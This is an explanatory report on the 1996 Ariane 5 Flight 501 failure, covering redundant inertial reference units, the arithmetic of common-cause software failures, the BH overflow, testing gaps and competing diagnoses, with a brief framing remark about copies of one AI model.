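# Ariane 5 Flight 501: Why Identical Software Defeated a Redundant Guidance System, and What It Implies for Copies of One AI Model

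## What a backup unit protects against

Redundancy means installing more equipment than a job needs, so that the job still gets done when some of it breaks. Airliners have more than one engine and more than one hydraulic system for this reason. The European launcher Ariane 5 had two identical units for measuring its motion, but on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, both stopped almost together and the rocket was lost. To understand how a spare can fail along with the unit it backs up, we need to know which kinds of failure a spare guards against. The same question arises wherever people rely on several copies of one design to cover for each other, including copies of one AI model.

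The devices on Ariane 5 were inertial reference units. Each contained gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer, which calculated which way the rocket was pointing and how it was moving. The rocket's on-board computer used those figures to aim the engine nozzles, so without a working unit it could not correct a drift off course.

Carrying two of them was ordinary practice. Lions (1996), in *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure*, the report of the Inquiry Board that he chaired, called the flight control system standard in design; it also had two on-board computers and duplicates of a number of other units. Aviation works on the same principle. In the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A*, an older circular from the US aviation regulator, the purpose of redundancy is to keep a function going after any single failure, or after some other stated number of failures. (The current edition is the FAA's *System Design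 and Analysis* (2024).)

### Hot standby and majority voting

A second unit helps only if the system detects that the first has failed and acts on the failure. Butler (2008), in *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance*, a NASA introduction to the field, stresses that redundancy alone does not make a system fault tolerant. A failure is easy to detect when the device stops producing output, but harder when it keeps running and produces wrong numbers. Engineers usually use one of two arrangements, which differ mainly in how they handle wrong numbers.

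In a hot standby arrangement, one unit does the work while a backup runs alongside it, ready to take over at once. On Ariane 5, the on-board computer switched to the backup inertial reference unit as soon as it detected a failure of the active one, provided that the backup was itself working. A cold spare stays off until the system needs it, so it draws no power and hardly ages, but it has to start up and load its data before it can take over. This would not work for an inertial reference unit in flight because, as Lions explained, a unit that has shut down cannot easily recalculate the rocket's attitude, and on earlier Ariane rockets a normal alignment on the ground took 45 minutes or more. The backup therefore has to be running before lift-off. The drawback, according to Butler, is that a hot spare works under the same operating conditions as the active unit and can fail just as the active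 unit can.

Majority voting needs at least three units. All of them do the same calculation, and a voter passes on the value that most of them produce. If one of three units goes wrong, the other two outvote it, and designers do not have to predict what the fault might look like. Two units are too few because a disagreement does not show which one is wrong. Designers can still use a pair as a self-checking unit that shuts down when its two halves disagree and leaves the work to another such pair, which takes four processors in total. An even number of voters can tie. In Butler's example, four processors decide whether to release a parachute. If two healthy ones report yes and two faulty ones report no, the voter may well choose wrongly.

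How the voter compares answers depends on how closely the units are synchronized. If their clocks agree and they receive identical inputs, healthy units match bit for bit, so any difference indicates a fault. If they read their sensors at slightly different moments, even healthy units give slightly different answers, so the voter takes the middle value. This works with three units and one fault because the middle value either comes from a healthy unit or lies between the values from two healthy units.

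Both arrangements catch only some errors. A standby system takes over only when a unit stops or reports a fault, and a voter detects only disagreement between units. If three units produce the same wrong number, an exact-match voter passes it on. The switching and voting logic can also contain mistakes. According to Butler, most of the problems found in flight tests of the AFTI F-16, an experimental fighter, were in the logic that managed the redundancy.

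### Breakdowns and design errors

A random hardware failure is the breakdown of one physical unit through wear or a defect in that unit, so there is little reason to expect its twin to fail in the same way at the same moment. A design error is a mistake in the specification, design or code. Every copy of the unit contains the error, and the same conditions trigger it in each.

*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) notes that hardware wears out, breaks, or suffers from electromagnetic fields and stray particles. Software does none of this, and any faults it has are there from the first day. According to ISO, engineers can estimate the rate of random failures, but nobody can predict with certainty whether one will occur, while a systematic failure occurs with probability 1 once certain conditions hold (reproduced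 in the drilling industry's IADC Lexicon, *Random Failure*). Lions wrote of Ariane that software "does not fail in the same sense as a mechanical system" because it is the expression of a highly detailed design.

We can still speak of the probability of a software failure because a program's inputs vary unpredictably. Butler and Finelli described a program as fixed, receiving an unpredictable stream of inputs and giving a right or wrong answer to each. Seen from outside, the wrong answers arrive at random, although the program would give the same wrong answer every time to the same input in the same state.

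Hardware can also have design errors, such as a logic mistake in a processor. In 2008, Butler knew of no safety-critical system lost to such an error, but many losses had come from errors in application software. The rest of this report therefore focuses on shared software errors.

When several redundant units fail from one shared cause, engineers call it a common-cause failure. The cause can be a software bug, and Butler also lists compiler errors, manufacturing defects, lightning and the shock of launch. Units that share a power supply can also fail together. NASA's risk assessment course, *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training*, gives a mechanical example of two valves on redundant lines, alike in design and manufacture, with the same workload and environment. The chance that both fail is higher than their separate failure rates would suggest. Identical software links failures much more closely.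 Prokop (2022), in *Software Common Mode Failure Incidence*, observed that engineers replicate processors to guard against hardware faults but often load the same software onto all of them, so a software failure would normally affect every processor in the same way at the same time.

A common cause destroys failure independence, the condition that one unit's failure does not change the probability that another fails. An engineer can multiply the two units' failure probabilities to get the chance of losing both only if this condition holds. Independence takes work to achieve even for hardware. Butler and Finelli thought it reasonable to assume for physical faults if the units have separate housings, separate power supplies, electrical isolation from one another and enough shielding from the environment. The FAA circular lists isolation as a principle separate from redundancy and gives "independence"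 as another name for it. These measures can keep out heat and stray current, but they do not protect against a mistake in the code that both units run, because each unit already contains it.

### The arithmetic of a shared error

Suppose, using made-up numbers for illustration, that each inertial reference unit breaks down with probability p = 0.001 per flight. If the two units fail independently, both break down on the same flight with probability p² = 0.000001, or once in a million flights, so the backup makes a total loss of inertial reference data a thousand times rarer.

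Now suppose that both units run the same software, and that the software contains an error which stops any unit running it under certain flight conditions. Let q be the probability that a flight meets those conditions. There are two ways to lose both units. With probability q the conditions arise, and both stop. With probability 1 − q they do not arise, and the rocket loses both units only if each breaks down by itself, which has probability p². The total is

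q + (1 − q)p².

If q is also 0.001, this comes to about 0.001. A rocket with a single unit would lose that unit with probability q + (1 − q)p, or about 0.002. So the backup halves the risk, whereas simply multiplying the failure probabilities gave a thousandfold reduction. The table gives the expected number of flights per million that lose every unit, assuming one working unit is enough.

| Probability q of meeting the triggering conditions | One unit | Two identical units | Three identical units |
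|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 0.000001 | 1,001 | 2 | 1.001 |
| 0.001 | 1,999 | 1,001 | 1,000.001 |

A third identical unit leaves q unchanged. In the bottom row, it saves one flight per million, while correcting the error would save a thousand per million. The middle row shows how rare the error must be for the second unit to provide most of its theoretical benefit. Even a one-in-a-million error doubles the losses of the two-unit rocket.

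Anyone who tested the units separately could miss this. In the bottom row, each unit fails about twice in a thousand flights, from breakdown and software error combined. Multiplying the two units' failure rates predicts about four double failures in a million flights, but the actual figure is about a thousand. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) measures such gaps with a dependency factor, which is the actual rate of joint failure divided by the rate expected if the units failed independently. The factor is 1 for independent units and about 250 here.

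Voting changes the hardware term but not the software term. A three-unit voter fails when at least two units fail. If failures are independent, the probability of this is 3p² − 2p³, or about three in a million here. There are three possible pairs, and the subtraction corrects for counting a triple failure more than once. The voter's failure probability is slightly worse than that of a standby pair with flawless switching, which needs only one working unit, but the voter also catches a unit that keeps running and gives wrong answers. With the shared error, the voter's failure probability becomes q + (1 − q)(3p² − 2p³), which is again about 0.001.

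Butler and Finelli used the same voting formula to show how much a system's reliability depends on its programs failing independently. Their example has three separately written programs, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any one run, running once a second for an hour. If the programs fail independently, the chance of system failure is about one in a hundred million. Otherwise, it could be anywhere between zero and about one in a hundred, and it can't be determined from the programs' individual failure rates alone.

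Adding more units widens the gap between the calculation that assumes independent failures and the one that allows for a shared cause. Ten components that each fail with probability 0.01 would all fail with probability 10⁻²⁰ if they were independent. If one in a hundred of each component's failures came from a cause that all ten share, that probability would rise to about 10⁻⁴.

### What identical units do achieve

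Identical redundancy is still useful. In the top row of the table, parts that each break once in a thousand flights combine into a function that almost never fails. Butler and Finelli doubted that the method would carry over to software, but they accepted that it had worked against physical failures. It also helps with temporary upsets. If radiation flips a bit in one computer's memory, the hardware is undamaged but its data are wrong, and the healthy computers can outvote it and replace the corrupted values with their own. Even in the bottom row, the second unit removes nearly all of the risk from breakdowns, so the remaining risk is almost entirely q.

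The value of q on a real vehicle is much harder to determine. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* categorises 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023, so q is certainly not zero across the industry. But a list of incidents doesn't give a failure rate, because it leaves out the flights on which nothing went wrong. Testing is also impractical when the requirement is strict. For a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions, Butler and Finelli calculated that ten copies on continuous test would take about 114,000 years on average to show a single failure. Ten thousand copies would still need 114 years. An engineer can calculate the tiny probability of a double breakdown from component data by assuming that breakdowns are independent, but can't calculate the probability of a shared error this way.

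Copies of the same software fail together only if they all receive inputs that trigger the error. Designers sometimes feed the copies different data for this reason, but the independence this provides is typically limited, according to *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, an article in a safety journal. Engineers who restart a program after a crash similarly hope that the next sensor readings will differ enough to avoid the bug. Two inertial reference units on one rocket are unlikely to receive such different inputs, because they measure the same motion and a hot standby must track that motion continuously to be ready to take over.

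## The 39 seconds of Flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 was at Kourou, in French Guiana, carrying four scientific satellites. Controllers held the countdown seven minutes before ignition because visibility was too poor, resumed it when the weather cleared, and gave the command to ignite the main engine at 09:33:59 local time. Engineers count flight times from that moment, which they call H0. The rocket flew normally until almost 37 seconds after H0 and began to break up at about 39 seconds.

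### From the sensors to the nozzles

The laser gyroscopes and accelerometers in each inertial reference unit were fixed to the rocket, an arrangement known as a strap-down platform. Each unit sent its results over a shared data line, the databus, to the on-board computer. The computer's flight program steered the rocket by using hydraulic actuators to swivel the nozzles of the two solid boosters and the Vulcain main engine.

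SRI 2 was the active unit on this flight and SRI 1 was the hot standby, as Lions numbered them in the Inquiry Board's report. They had identical hardware and software, and their design, especially the software, was practically the same as that of a unit already flying on Ariane 4.

Most of the times below come from Lions. The lift-off time and the interval for the booster nozzles come from *Flight 501 failure* (1996), a press release the European Space Agency (ESA) issued two days after the accident.

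| Time from H0 | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 s | The inertial reference units enter flight mode, with the alignment function still running |
| 0 | Command to ignite the main engine |
| +7.5 s | The boosters ignite and the rocket lifts off |
| +36.7 s | The backup unit, SRI 1, stops |
| About 0.05 s later | The active unit, SRI 2, stops |
| +37 s to +39 s | The booster nozzles swing to their limits, followed by the main engine's nozzle |
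| About +39 s | The rocket breaks up and destroys itself |
| +47 s | The alignment function would have switched itself off |

### A calculation meant for the launch pad

Before a launch, the alignment function of an inertial reference unit uses gravity to find which way is down and the Earth's rotation to find which way is north. The calculation assumes that the rocket is standing still at a known place. According to Lions, once the rocket moves, the function treats its real movements as sensor errors and produces meaningless results.

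On Ariane 5 the function had no use after lift-off, but it kept running for 50 seconds from the start of flight mode. The setting came from Ariane 4, where it allowed a quick restart if controllers stopped the countdown in its last seconds.

One of the function's results was a number called BH, for horizontal bias, which indicated how precise the alignment was. BH was related to the horizontal velocity that the unit sensed. A rocket on the pad has no horizontal velocity, so presumably any that the unit sensed there was treated as a sign of error. In flight, BH reflected the rocket's real horizontal velocity.

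Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. FlightGlobal, the website of the magazine *Flight International*, put Ariane 5's horizontal velocity at 60 metres per second at H0 + 30 s, which would make Ariane 4's about 12. Flight 501 wasn't unusually fast for an Ariane 5. *Ariane-5*, by de Dalmau and Gigou of ESA's Ariane department, reported that after 30 seconds of flight the rocket was slightly slower than predicted (Mach 0.53 rather than 0.56) and 100 metres too low. Both figures were within specification. It is therefore reasonable to infer that a flight exactly on plan would have hit the same fault. The Lions Board supports this inference, since it concluded that a ground test using the predicted flight data would have exposed the fault.

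### The overflow and the shutdown rule

The software calculated BH as a 64-bit floating-point number and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which has a much smaller range. Sixteen bits have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible patterns, which in this format represent the whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. At H0 + 36.7 s, BH in the backup unit was above the upper limit and too large to convert. The Lions report does not give the value.

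The attempted conversion caused an Operand Error. This is an exception, a signal that interrupts a program when the processor cannot carry out an instruction. Code can handle an exception, for instance by substituting the largest permitted value and letting the program continue. The programmers had protected several similar conversions in the same part of the code but not this one, because they believed BH could not get near the limit.

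Because no local protection caught the exception, the system specification's general rule applied. After any exception, the unit had to report the failure on the databus, store the details in a memory chip that keeps its contents without power, and shut down its processor. SRI 1 stopped, and about 0.05 seconds later SRI 2 stopped for the same reason.

The rule makes sense for a random hardware failure, because shutting down a faulty unit keeps bad data away from the steering and the rocket has a healthy spare. Lions traced the rule to a habit in the Ariane programme of considering only failures of this kind. But on Flight 501 the rule led to what the Board called the "switch-off of two still healthy critical units of equipment". Both units had correctly detected that a number didn't fit, and that number belonged to a calculation the flight did not need. Shutting them down turned this harmless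 error into the loss of all attitude data.

Neither unit could restart in flight. According to Lions, the loss of the mission became inevitable at the second shutdown, when the rocket was still pointing the right way.

### Two seconds without attitude data

After it failed, SRI 2 kept transmitting over the databus, but it sent mostly diagnostic information about its own computer. The on-board computer read this as flight data showing that the rocket was pointing well away from its proper direction. The flight program therefore commanded a large correction for a deviation that, as Lions put it, "had not occurred".

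At H0 + 37 s the rocket was at 3,500 metres and travelling at 857 kilometres an hour, according to ESA. The booster nozzles swung to their limits, and the main engine's nozzle followed slightly later. The rocket turned until its axis was more than 20 degrees from the direction of the oncoming air. At that speed the air pressed on its side hard enough to tear the boosters from the main stage. This broke the links meant to trigger the self-destruct system when severed, and the system worked as designed.

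The misreading of the diagnostic data as flight data determined how the rocket was destroyed, and probably how soon. A commentary from the University of Bielefeld (1998) described the steering commands as "garbage in, garbage out", since the on-board computer worked correctly on meaningless input. But separating error messages from flight data would not have saved the mission, because both units had stopped and the on-board computer had no valid attitude data to use instead. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996), a study for the French computing institute INRIA, listed the failure to separate them as a distinct design fault but also concluded that correcting it would not have prevented the loss.

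### What the accident cost

The four satellites belonged to Cluster, a mission to study in three dimensions how the solar wind affects the Earth's magnetic field. ESA's *History of Cluster 1* (1999) describes the loss as ten years of work. Search teams found most of the satellites' remains, but none were fit to fly.

Published estimates of the cost differ by a factor of about two. Le Lann gave 1.9 billion French francs, or about $370 million, along with a one-year delay to the Ariane 5 programme. In a newspaper article from the time, *Bang! went $7bn research, pounds 500m in kit, 10 years' work*, Wilkie (1996) put the uninsured rocket and payload at around £500 million, or about $760 million at the exchange rate implied in the article. The Bielefeld commentary quotes a third estimate, by the software engineer Robert Baber, of about 1,200 million German marks. None of these figures comes with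 a breakdown, so the gap may only reflect what each one includes. The satellites alone could account for much of it, because Aviation Week's *Ariane 5 Explosion Dooms Science Mission* describes Cluster as a $500 million project.

Furniss, writing in *Flight International* after the Board had reported, put the additional cost of the corrective measures at up to $320 million. ESA decided in March 1997 to rebuild Cluster. According to the Max Planck Institute for Solar System Research's *The Aborted Launch of Cluster I*, the replacements were as close to exact copies as the builders could manage, and two Russian Soyuz rockets launched them in the summer of 2000.

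### How investigators established the sequence

The rocket sent measurements to the ground until H0 + 42 s, about three seconds after it began to break up. They showed that the flight was normal until the backup unit failed, that the active unit failed immediately afterwards, and that the nozzles then moved. Within two days of the accident, ESA reported that the boosters and the main engine had worked correctly and that the electrical and software system was the suspected cause.

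However, the transmitted data included failure details only for SRI 1, because the designers had provided for only one inertial reference unit, whichever failed first, to send them to the ground. For details of the failure of SRI 2, which had been supplying the steering data, investigators needed the hardware itself. It had come down somewhere in about 12 square kilometres of mangrove swamp and savanna. De Dalmau and Gigou describe a search by almost a hundred people over several weeks, using helicopters and amphibious vehicles, with the inertial reference units and on-board computers among the first priorities. The searchers recovered both inertial reference units.

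The shutdown rule helped the investigation somewhat, because it required each unit to store the details of its failure before stopping. Investigators read the memories and determined precisely what each computer had been doing when the exception occurred. The Board also checked the program code and found it consistent with this account. Finally, engineers ran the inertial reference software on a ground computer, using Flight 501's actual trajectory as input, and reproduced the chain of events that led to the units' failure. Lions considered the technical causes "established beyond reasonable doubt".

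This evidence is strong because its parts are largely independent. The memory readouts show what happened inside these two units, and the simulation shows that the software does the same thing when given the same motion. A chance hardware fault in both units at once would explain the transmitted data, but not why the software failed in the same way on a different computer.

From H0 + 22 s, the hydraulic pressure in the actuators of the main engine's nozzle began to fluctuate about ten times a second. Because the accident ended with nozzles in extreme positions, investigators also had to rule this out as a cause. The Board considered the fluctuation significant but unrelated to the failure, and later tests pointed to buffeting by the air around the rocket's tail. The recorded commands from the on-board computer are enough to explain the nozzle movements.

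Le Lann, in *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, notes that flights 502 and 503 had the alignment function disabled after lift-off, and counts both as successes. These flights fit the Board's account but add little evidence for it, because engineers had also changed many other things by then.

### The gap between the two failures

Published accounts put the time between the two shutdowns at 0.05 seconds, 72 milliseconds or 20 milliseconds. The first is the Inquiry Board's finding, marked "approx." in its report. The second comes from a misreading of that report. Lions wrote that the backup had stopped "during the previous data cycle (72 milliseconds period)", and Le Lann, among others, took this to mean that it stopped 72 milliseconds before the active unit.

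But 72 milliseconds is the length of one cycle, and two events in neighbouring cycles can be anywhere from almost 0 to almost 144 milliseconds apart, depending on when in each cycle they occur. The statement about cycles is therefore compatible with both a gap of 0.05 seconds and the 20 milliseconds that FlightGlobal gives without a source, but it cannot be used to calculate the gap. The Board had the transmitted data and the memory readouts, so its figure is more reliable.

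The Lions report does not explain why two units running identical software failed 0.05 seconds apart, but small differences between their sensors would be enough. By H0 + 36.7 s the rocket had been flying for about 29 seconds. If its horizontal velocity was growing steadily, it grew by about 0.2 per cent in the next 0.05 seconds, so a difference of that size between the two units' values of BH would make one cross the limit 0.05 seconds before the other. The units may also have carried out the conversion at slightly different moments. Either way, the differences between the two units were far too small to keep one below the limit.

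The other interval that matters is the one the rocket failed to survive. The alignment function was due to run for 50 seconds from H0 − 3 s, so it would have ended at

−3 + 50 = 47 seconds after H0.

The backup overflowed at 36.7 seconds, 10.3 seconds before the function would have ended. After that, the software would no longer have converted BH, however large the rocket's horizontal velocity became, so this error could not have stopped either unit.

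André Van Gaver, who headed the Ariane 5 programme office at ESA, made the same point to FlightGlobal with a slightly different number. He thought the flight would probably have succeeded with another eight seconds, and "we would have been none the wiser". He may have been right about the rest of the rocket, since the flight data showed few other anomalies and none that called for important design changes, but the upper stage never fired. A success would also have left the error in place, with only a few seconds and a little horizontal velocity between a normal flight and the loss of both units.

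### Would a different arrangement have saved the flight?

It is worth asking whether each of three changes would have altered this sequence. The Board discussed only the third, so the conclusions about the first two are inferred from its findings.

A third inertial reference unit of the same design would have sensed the same motion, calculated nearly the same BH and applied the same shutdown rule. To help, it would have had to keep working for 10.3 seconds after the first failure, until the alignment function ended. The second unit lasted only about 0.05 seconds after that failure. Majority voting would not have helped either, because units that have shut down supply nothing to compare. Le Lann also concluded that the system had too few units by the usual standards of fault tolerance, but that more of the same kind would not have prevented this loss. In the formula for two identical units,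 the probability q of meeting the triggering conditions was practically zero on Ariane 4, whose trajectory kept BH safely within range while the function ran. On Ariane 5, q was probably close to 1, and at that value the number of identical units makes no difference.

If the active unit had failed before the backup, the system would at first have behaved as intended. The on-board computer would have detected the failure and switched to the backup. About 0.05 seconds later, less than one data cycle, the backup would have overflowed too, so the computer might have received one set of good data from it, or none. The rocket needed at least one working unit, and it would still have lost the last one at the same moment as on the real flight. The main difference would have been for the investigators, because the ground would have received the active unit's failure details instead of the backup's.

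The Lions report suggested that the computers "could have continued to provide their best estimates" of attitude, and the Board recommended that no sensor should ever stop sending the best data it has. The Board did not claim outright that this would have saved Flight 501, but its findings suggest it would have. The gyroscopes and accelerometers were working, and the exception arose in a function whose results the flight didn't use. If the software had abandoned the conversion of BH and carried on with everything else, the attitude data should have stayed correct. The same error might have recurred at every attempt until H0 + 47 s and then stopped.

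How useful a "best estimate" is depends on how the unit produces it. A unit could skip the failed calculation and keep measuring the rocket's motion, or it could only repeat its last good values. Repeated values become less accurate every second as the rocket turns and accelerates. They might be good enough for a brief interruption, but the published findings do not establish whether they could have guided Flight 501 through ten seconds of powered flight.

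Continuing after an error is also risky, because a unit with broken hardware may send plausible but wrong estimates, which the shutdown rule was meant to prevent. Each unit therefore needs to report its errors to the on-board computer, so that the computer can use the other unit if that one is sound and fall back on imperfect data only if both have reported errors. The original design provided for one failed unit and a healthy spare, but not for errors in both units.

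ESA's response to the Board's report, *Ariane 501* (1996), promised both kinds of correction: no processor shutdown when a unit detects a fault, and a review of how the launcher handles double failures. De Dalmau and Gigou reported in early 1997 that engineers had switched off the alignment function in flight and rewritten the exception handling so that exceptions no longer stopped the processor. If a processor stopped anyway, its output would freeze at the last valid values instead of changing to diagnostics. The engineers also looked for the same behavior elsewhere in the rocket, and decided that the backup on-board computer should no longer shut off its processor after an anomaly.

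## Why the error reached the launch pad, and who disputes the cause

While designing the inertial reference software, the programmers examined every operation that might raise an exception and found seven variables that could overflow when converted from floating point to integer. They protected four and left three unprotected, including BH. Several later decisions, most of them reasonable on their own, kept anyone from noticing that this choice was unsafe on Ariane 5.

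### Three unprotected variables

People on the project told the Inquiry Board that they had not protected all seven variables because each check takes processor time, and the unit's processor was meant to be busy at most 80 per cent of the time. Real-time systems often keep such a margin so that results arrive on time. The Board did not publish the processor's actual load, so it is unclear whether three more checks would have exceeded the target. Le Lann asked why the target was 80 per cent and what meeting it had proved.

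The target explains why some variables went unprotected, but not why BH was among them. The programmers argued that each of the three unprotected variables was either physically limited or far below its limit. But nobody had fully worked out what values BH could take if the alignment function kept running after lift-off, and the Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check.

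Project partners at several contractual levels had agreed on which variables to protect, so the error was more than one programmer's oversight. Nobody had set out to hide the assumption, but outside reviewers had little chance of finding it because the source code contained no reference to the partners' reasons and the project's documentation was very large.

### A specification without a trajectory

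The partners also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements and specification for the inertial reference unit. Lions considered this even more important than the missing analysis of BH. The specification also omitted the limits imposed by the unit's design, such as the largest BH it could convert, so readers could not use it to check whether BH would exceed that limit on Ariane 5's trajectory.

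The Board did not explain why the partners left the trajectory out. Garlington was an engineer who had worked on flight control software for the F-16 and F-22 fighters. In *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997), he took the omission to reflect an assumption that the two rockets' flight profiles were not significantly different.

The alignment function came from an Ariane 4 requirement more than ten years old. On Ariane 4, the units entered flight mode nine seconds before H0, and five seconds before H0 the launcher started operations that took several hours to reset. If controllers stopped the countdown between those two points, they could restart it quickly, as long as the units were still aligned. The function ran for 50 seconds because the ground equipment needed that long to regain full control. Controllers had used the feature once, on Flight 33 in 1989.

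Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need the feature. The project kept it for "commonality", so that the two rockets could share software. The Board presumed that engineers thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4 unless they had to. That rule is sensible because any change to working code can introduce an error, but it ignores the risk of running the code unchanged on a different rocket. Le Lann replied that debugged software is no good if it does not do what the new system needs, and that engineers can easily remove one program from a set if they have kept the programs properly separate.

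### Why Ariane 4's record did not carry over

Ariane 4 had flown with the same type of unit and never suffered this overflow, because its trajectory kept BH well below the limit. Its many successful flights had therefore tested the unit under much the same conditions each time.

A rough calculation shows how little of Ariane 5's flight that test covered. Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the alignment function ran for about 40 seconds of flight on either rocket. If the velocity grew steadily on both, then after

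40 / 5 = 8 seconds

of flight, Ariane 5 was already moving horizontally as fast as an Ariane 4 ever did while the function was running. Everything after that was new to the software. The overflow came about 29 seconds after lift-off, when the horizontal velocity was roughly

5 × 29 / 40 ≈ 3.6

times the Ariane 4 maximum. Real rockets do not build up velocity so evenly, and BH may not have risen exactly in step with it. Still, the estimate suggests that the programmers were right about the large margin on Ariane 4, and that Ariane 5 used up all of it with ten seconds to go.

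Likewise, a record of success is evidence only about similar flights. If, for example, a hundred Ariane 4 flights had passed without an overflow, a statistician could say with 95 per cent confidence that q, the probability of a flight meeting the triggering conditions, was below about 3 per cent for flights of that kind. Ten thousand more such flights would not have shown that q was far higher on Ariane 5. Before Flight 502, Le Lann warned that even if Flights 502 and 503 succeeded, nobody could conclude from this that the on-board computing system was correct.

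### Tests without the real units

Engineers qualified the flight control system in steps, testing individual pieces of equipment, then the on-board computer's software, then the rocket's stages, then the whole system. Each step was supposed to check what the previous one could not.

In equipment tests, engineers rigorously tested the inertial reference unit under environmental conditions beyond those they expected on Ariane 5. But nobody tested it with the countdown, timing and trajectory of an Ariane 5 flight. A test bench cannot reproduce the acceleration of a launch, but engineers can feed the unit simulated accelerometer signals while a turntable rotates it. The Board concluded that such a test would have exposed the failure. Nobody ran one, mainly because the unit's specification contained no trajectory to test against.

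The other good opportunity came at the Functional Simulation Facility, run by the industrial architect, the company responsible for the whole launcher. Engineers there ran many closed-loop simulations of complete flights, in which the simulated rocket responds to the computer's steering commands and its new motion feeds back into the computer. The simulations covered normal flights, flights with degraded performance or unusual weather, and equipment failures. Much of the equipment was real, but both inertial reference units were simulated in software. Engineers used the real units only in some simpler tests, apparently of electrical connections and databus communication.

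The original plan had been to include the real units and replace the signals from their gyroscopes and accelerometers with simulated ones. In 1992 the project dropped this plan, for four reasons:

- The units should already count as fully qualified from the equipment tests.
- The on-board computer's navigation software needed very precise measurements, and the facility's electronics could not generate test signals of that precision.
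- Engineers could simulate failures only with a model, not with real equipment.
- The unit worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the facility's simulation in steps of 6, which complicated the connection and might reduce precision further.

The Board accepted all four arguments as technically valid but disagreed with the decision to leave the units out. A system test also has to show that the parts work together for the particular application, and the Board thought it clearly better to include the units, even with some loss of accuracy. Engineers could have checked the precision of the guidance separately, by analysis and computer simulation.

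The argument about failures matters most for redundancy. One purpose of the facility was to check that the system coped when a sensor failed. But a model of a sensor can fail only in ways that its writers thought of. Because the programme was concerned with random hardware failures, they would mostly have thought of one unit breaking down. Engineers could repeatedly watch the on-board computer switch to a healthy backup without ever seeing both units stop together.

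Nobody seems to have noticed that the two levels of testing also depended on each other. The system tests left out the real units because the equipment tests had qualified them, but the equipment tests had left out the trajectory. Furniss reported in *Flight International* that the manager of the Cluster project put it more bluntly, saying that management had refused to approve a system test when it chose the Ariane 4 equipment. The manager had just lost four satellites, and the Board described a technical decision rather than a refusal. In both accounts, though, the real units never went through the system test that could have exposed the error.

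### The Board's diagnosis

The Board attributed the loss of guidance and attitude information to "specification and design errors in the software of the inertial reference system". It added that reviews and tests had not included adequate analysis of that system or the complete flight control system. It considered the reviews a contributory factor because reviewers had not fully analysed the software's limitations or realised what could happen if the alignment function ran in flight.

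The Board thought these errors reflected the programme's general attitude to software. Engineers treated software as correct until someone showed that it was at fault, so when a unit raised an exception, they assumed its hardware had failed. The Board favoured assuming that software is faulty until the best accepted methods demonstrate that it is correct. It did not blame the supplier for the shutdown, because the supplier had followed the specification it was given.

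### Le Lann's case against identical redundancy

Le Lann accepted the Board's sequence of events but rejected its diagnosis. He argued that the programmers had made no error at all with respect to Flight 501. They had written a correct conversion procedure for an incomplete specification. The range of BH depends on how fast the rocket moves, which is a question of physics, and he thought system engineers should have settled it before anyone wrote code. (System engineering here means turning the customer's needs into a complete design, and dividing that design into parts that other specialists can build.)

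To support this, Le Lann argued that if the project had built the conversion into a chip with the same inadequate space for the result, the flight would have failed in the same way, and the Board would have reported a hardware design error. He considered the labels "hardware error" and "software error" meaningless here, because the mistake lay in a decision made before anyone chose between hardware and software.

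Le Lann's argument about redundancy follows from this. Engineers often design a system to survive the failure of up to f of its n units. They need f + 1 units if a failed unit goes silent, and 2f + 1 if it may send wrong values that the others have to outvote. Le Lann pointed out that these numbers hold only if the engineers can show that no single fault will make all n units fail identically. He allowed two ways to do this. They can prove that the requirements, the design, the sizes of its components and the implementation are free of faults, in which case identical redundancy is acceptable. Without that proof, they must use diverse redundancy. The Ariane programme had done neither, which he compared to "building on quicksand".

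This proposal's weakness is that a proof holds only for the requirements it starts from. If the partners had supplied Ariane 4's range of velocities, engineers could have proved the design correct for the wrong rocket. Le Lann answered that a proper method requires the customer to state the range for the rocket being built. That is a good answer, but much of the protection would then have come from asking for the range, which could have exposed the error without any proof.

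Some details of his analysis are also doubtful. He described BH as a value that the on-board computer used to steer the nozzles, but the Board described it as an internal indicator of alignment precision. He also suggested that checks in the on-board computer would have made up for the missing check on BH, but they could not have, because each unit stopped before it had a converted value to send. These mistakes do not affect his argument about identical units.

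Le Lann and the Board disagreed less than he suggested. ESA, summarising the Board's report, blamed "shortcomings in the system approach concerning the software", and several of the Board's recommendations concern specifications and cooperation between companies. They disagreed mainly about the architecture. The Board called the flight control system's redundancy "considerable" and criticised how the units handled errors. Le Lann considered two identical units the weakest redundancy imaginable and thought the Board had overlooked a serious design fault.

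### Reuse without a contract

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), two specialists in programming methods, offered a third diagnosis in *Design by Contract*. They rejected nearly all the usual explanations, arguing that management had procedures in place, that the programming language (Ada) could have caught the exception, and that the analysis behind the unprotected variables was right for Ariane 4. They found it unacceptable that engineers had reused software with no precise statement of the conditions under which it worked, but they did not consider reuse itself the real problem.

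They proposed attaching a "contract" to each piece of code. A contract includes a precondition, which the input must satisfy before the code runs, and a postcondition, which the code guarantees afterwards. For the conversion of BH, the precondition would be that BH is no larger than a stated maximum. Jézéquel and Meyer thought that contracts would "probably" have prevented the crash. Testers might have caught the error by switching on automatic checks of each precondition. More importantly, in their view, any competent review team would have compared every precondition with the values that Ariane 5 would supply. *Put it in the contract* (1997), the web version of their article, called reuse without a contract "sheer folly". Meyer had a stake in this because his company developed Eiffel, a programming language with contracts built in.

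Garlington replied that the review would have worked only if several things had gone right. The programmers would have had to write down, correctly, a condition they thought could not be violated. Reviewers with the right expertise would then have had to read it, take it seriously among many others, and know what values to compare it with. He doubted each step, but his doubt about the last is the most damaging. The supplier's reviewers did not have Ariane 5's flight profile because the partners had agreed to leave it out. A reviewer from the prime contractor might have had it, but might also have taken part in that agreement.

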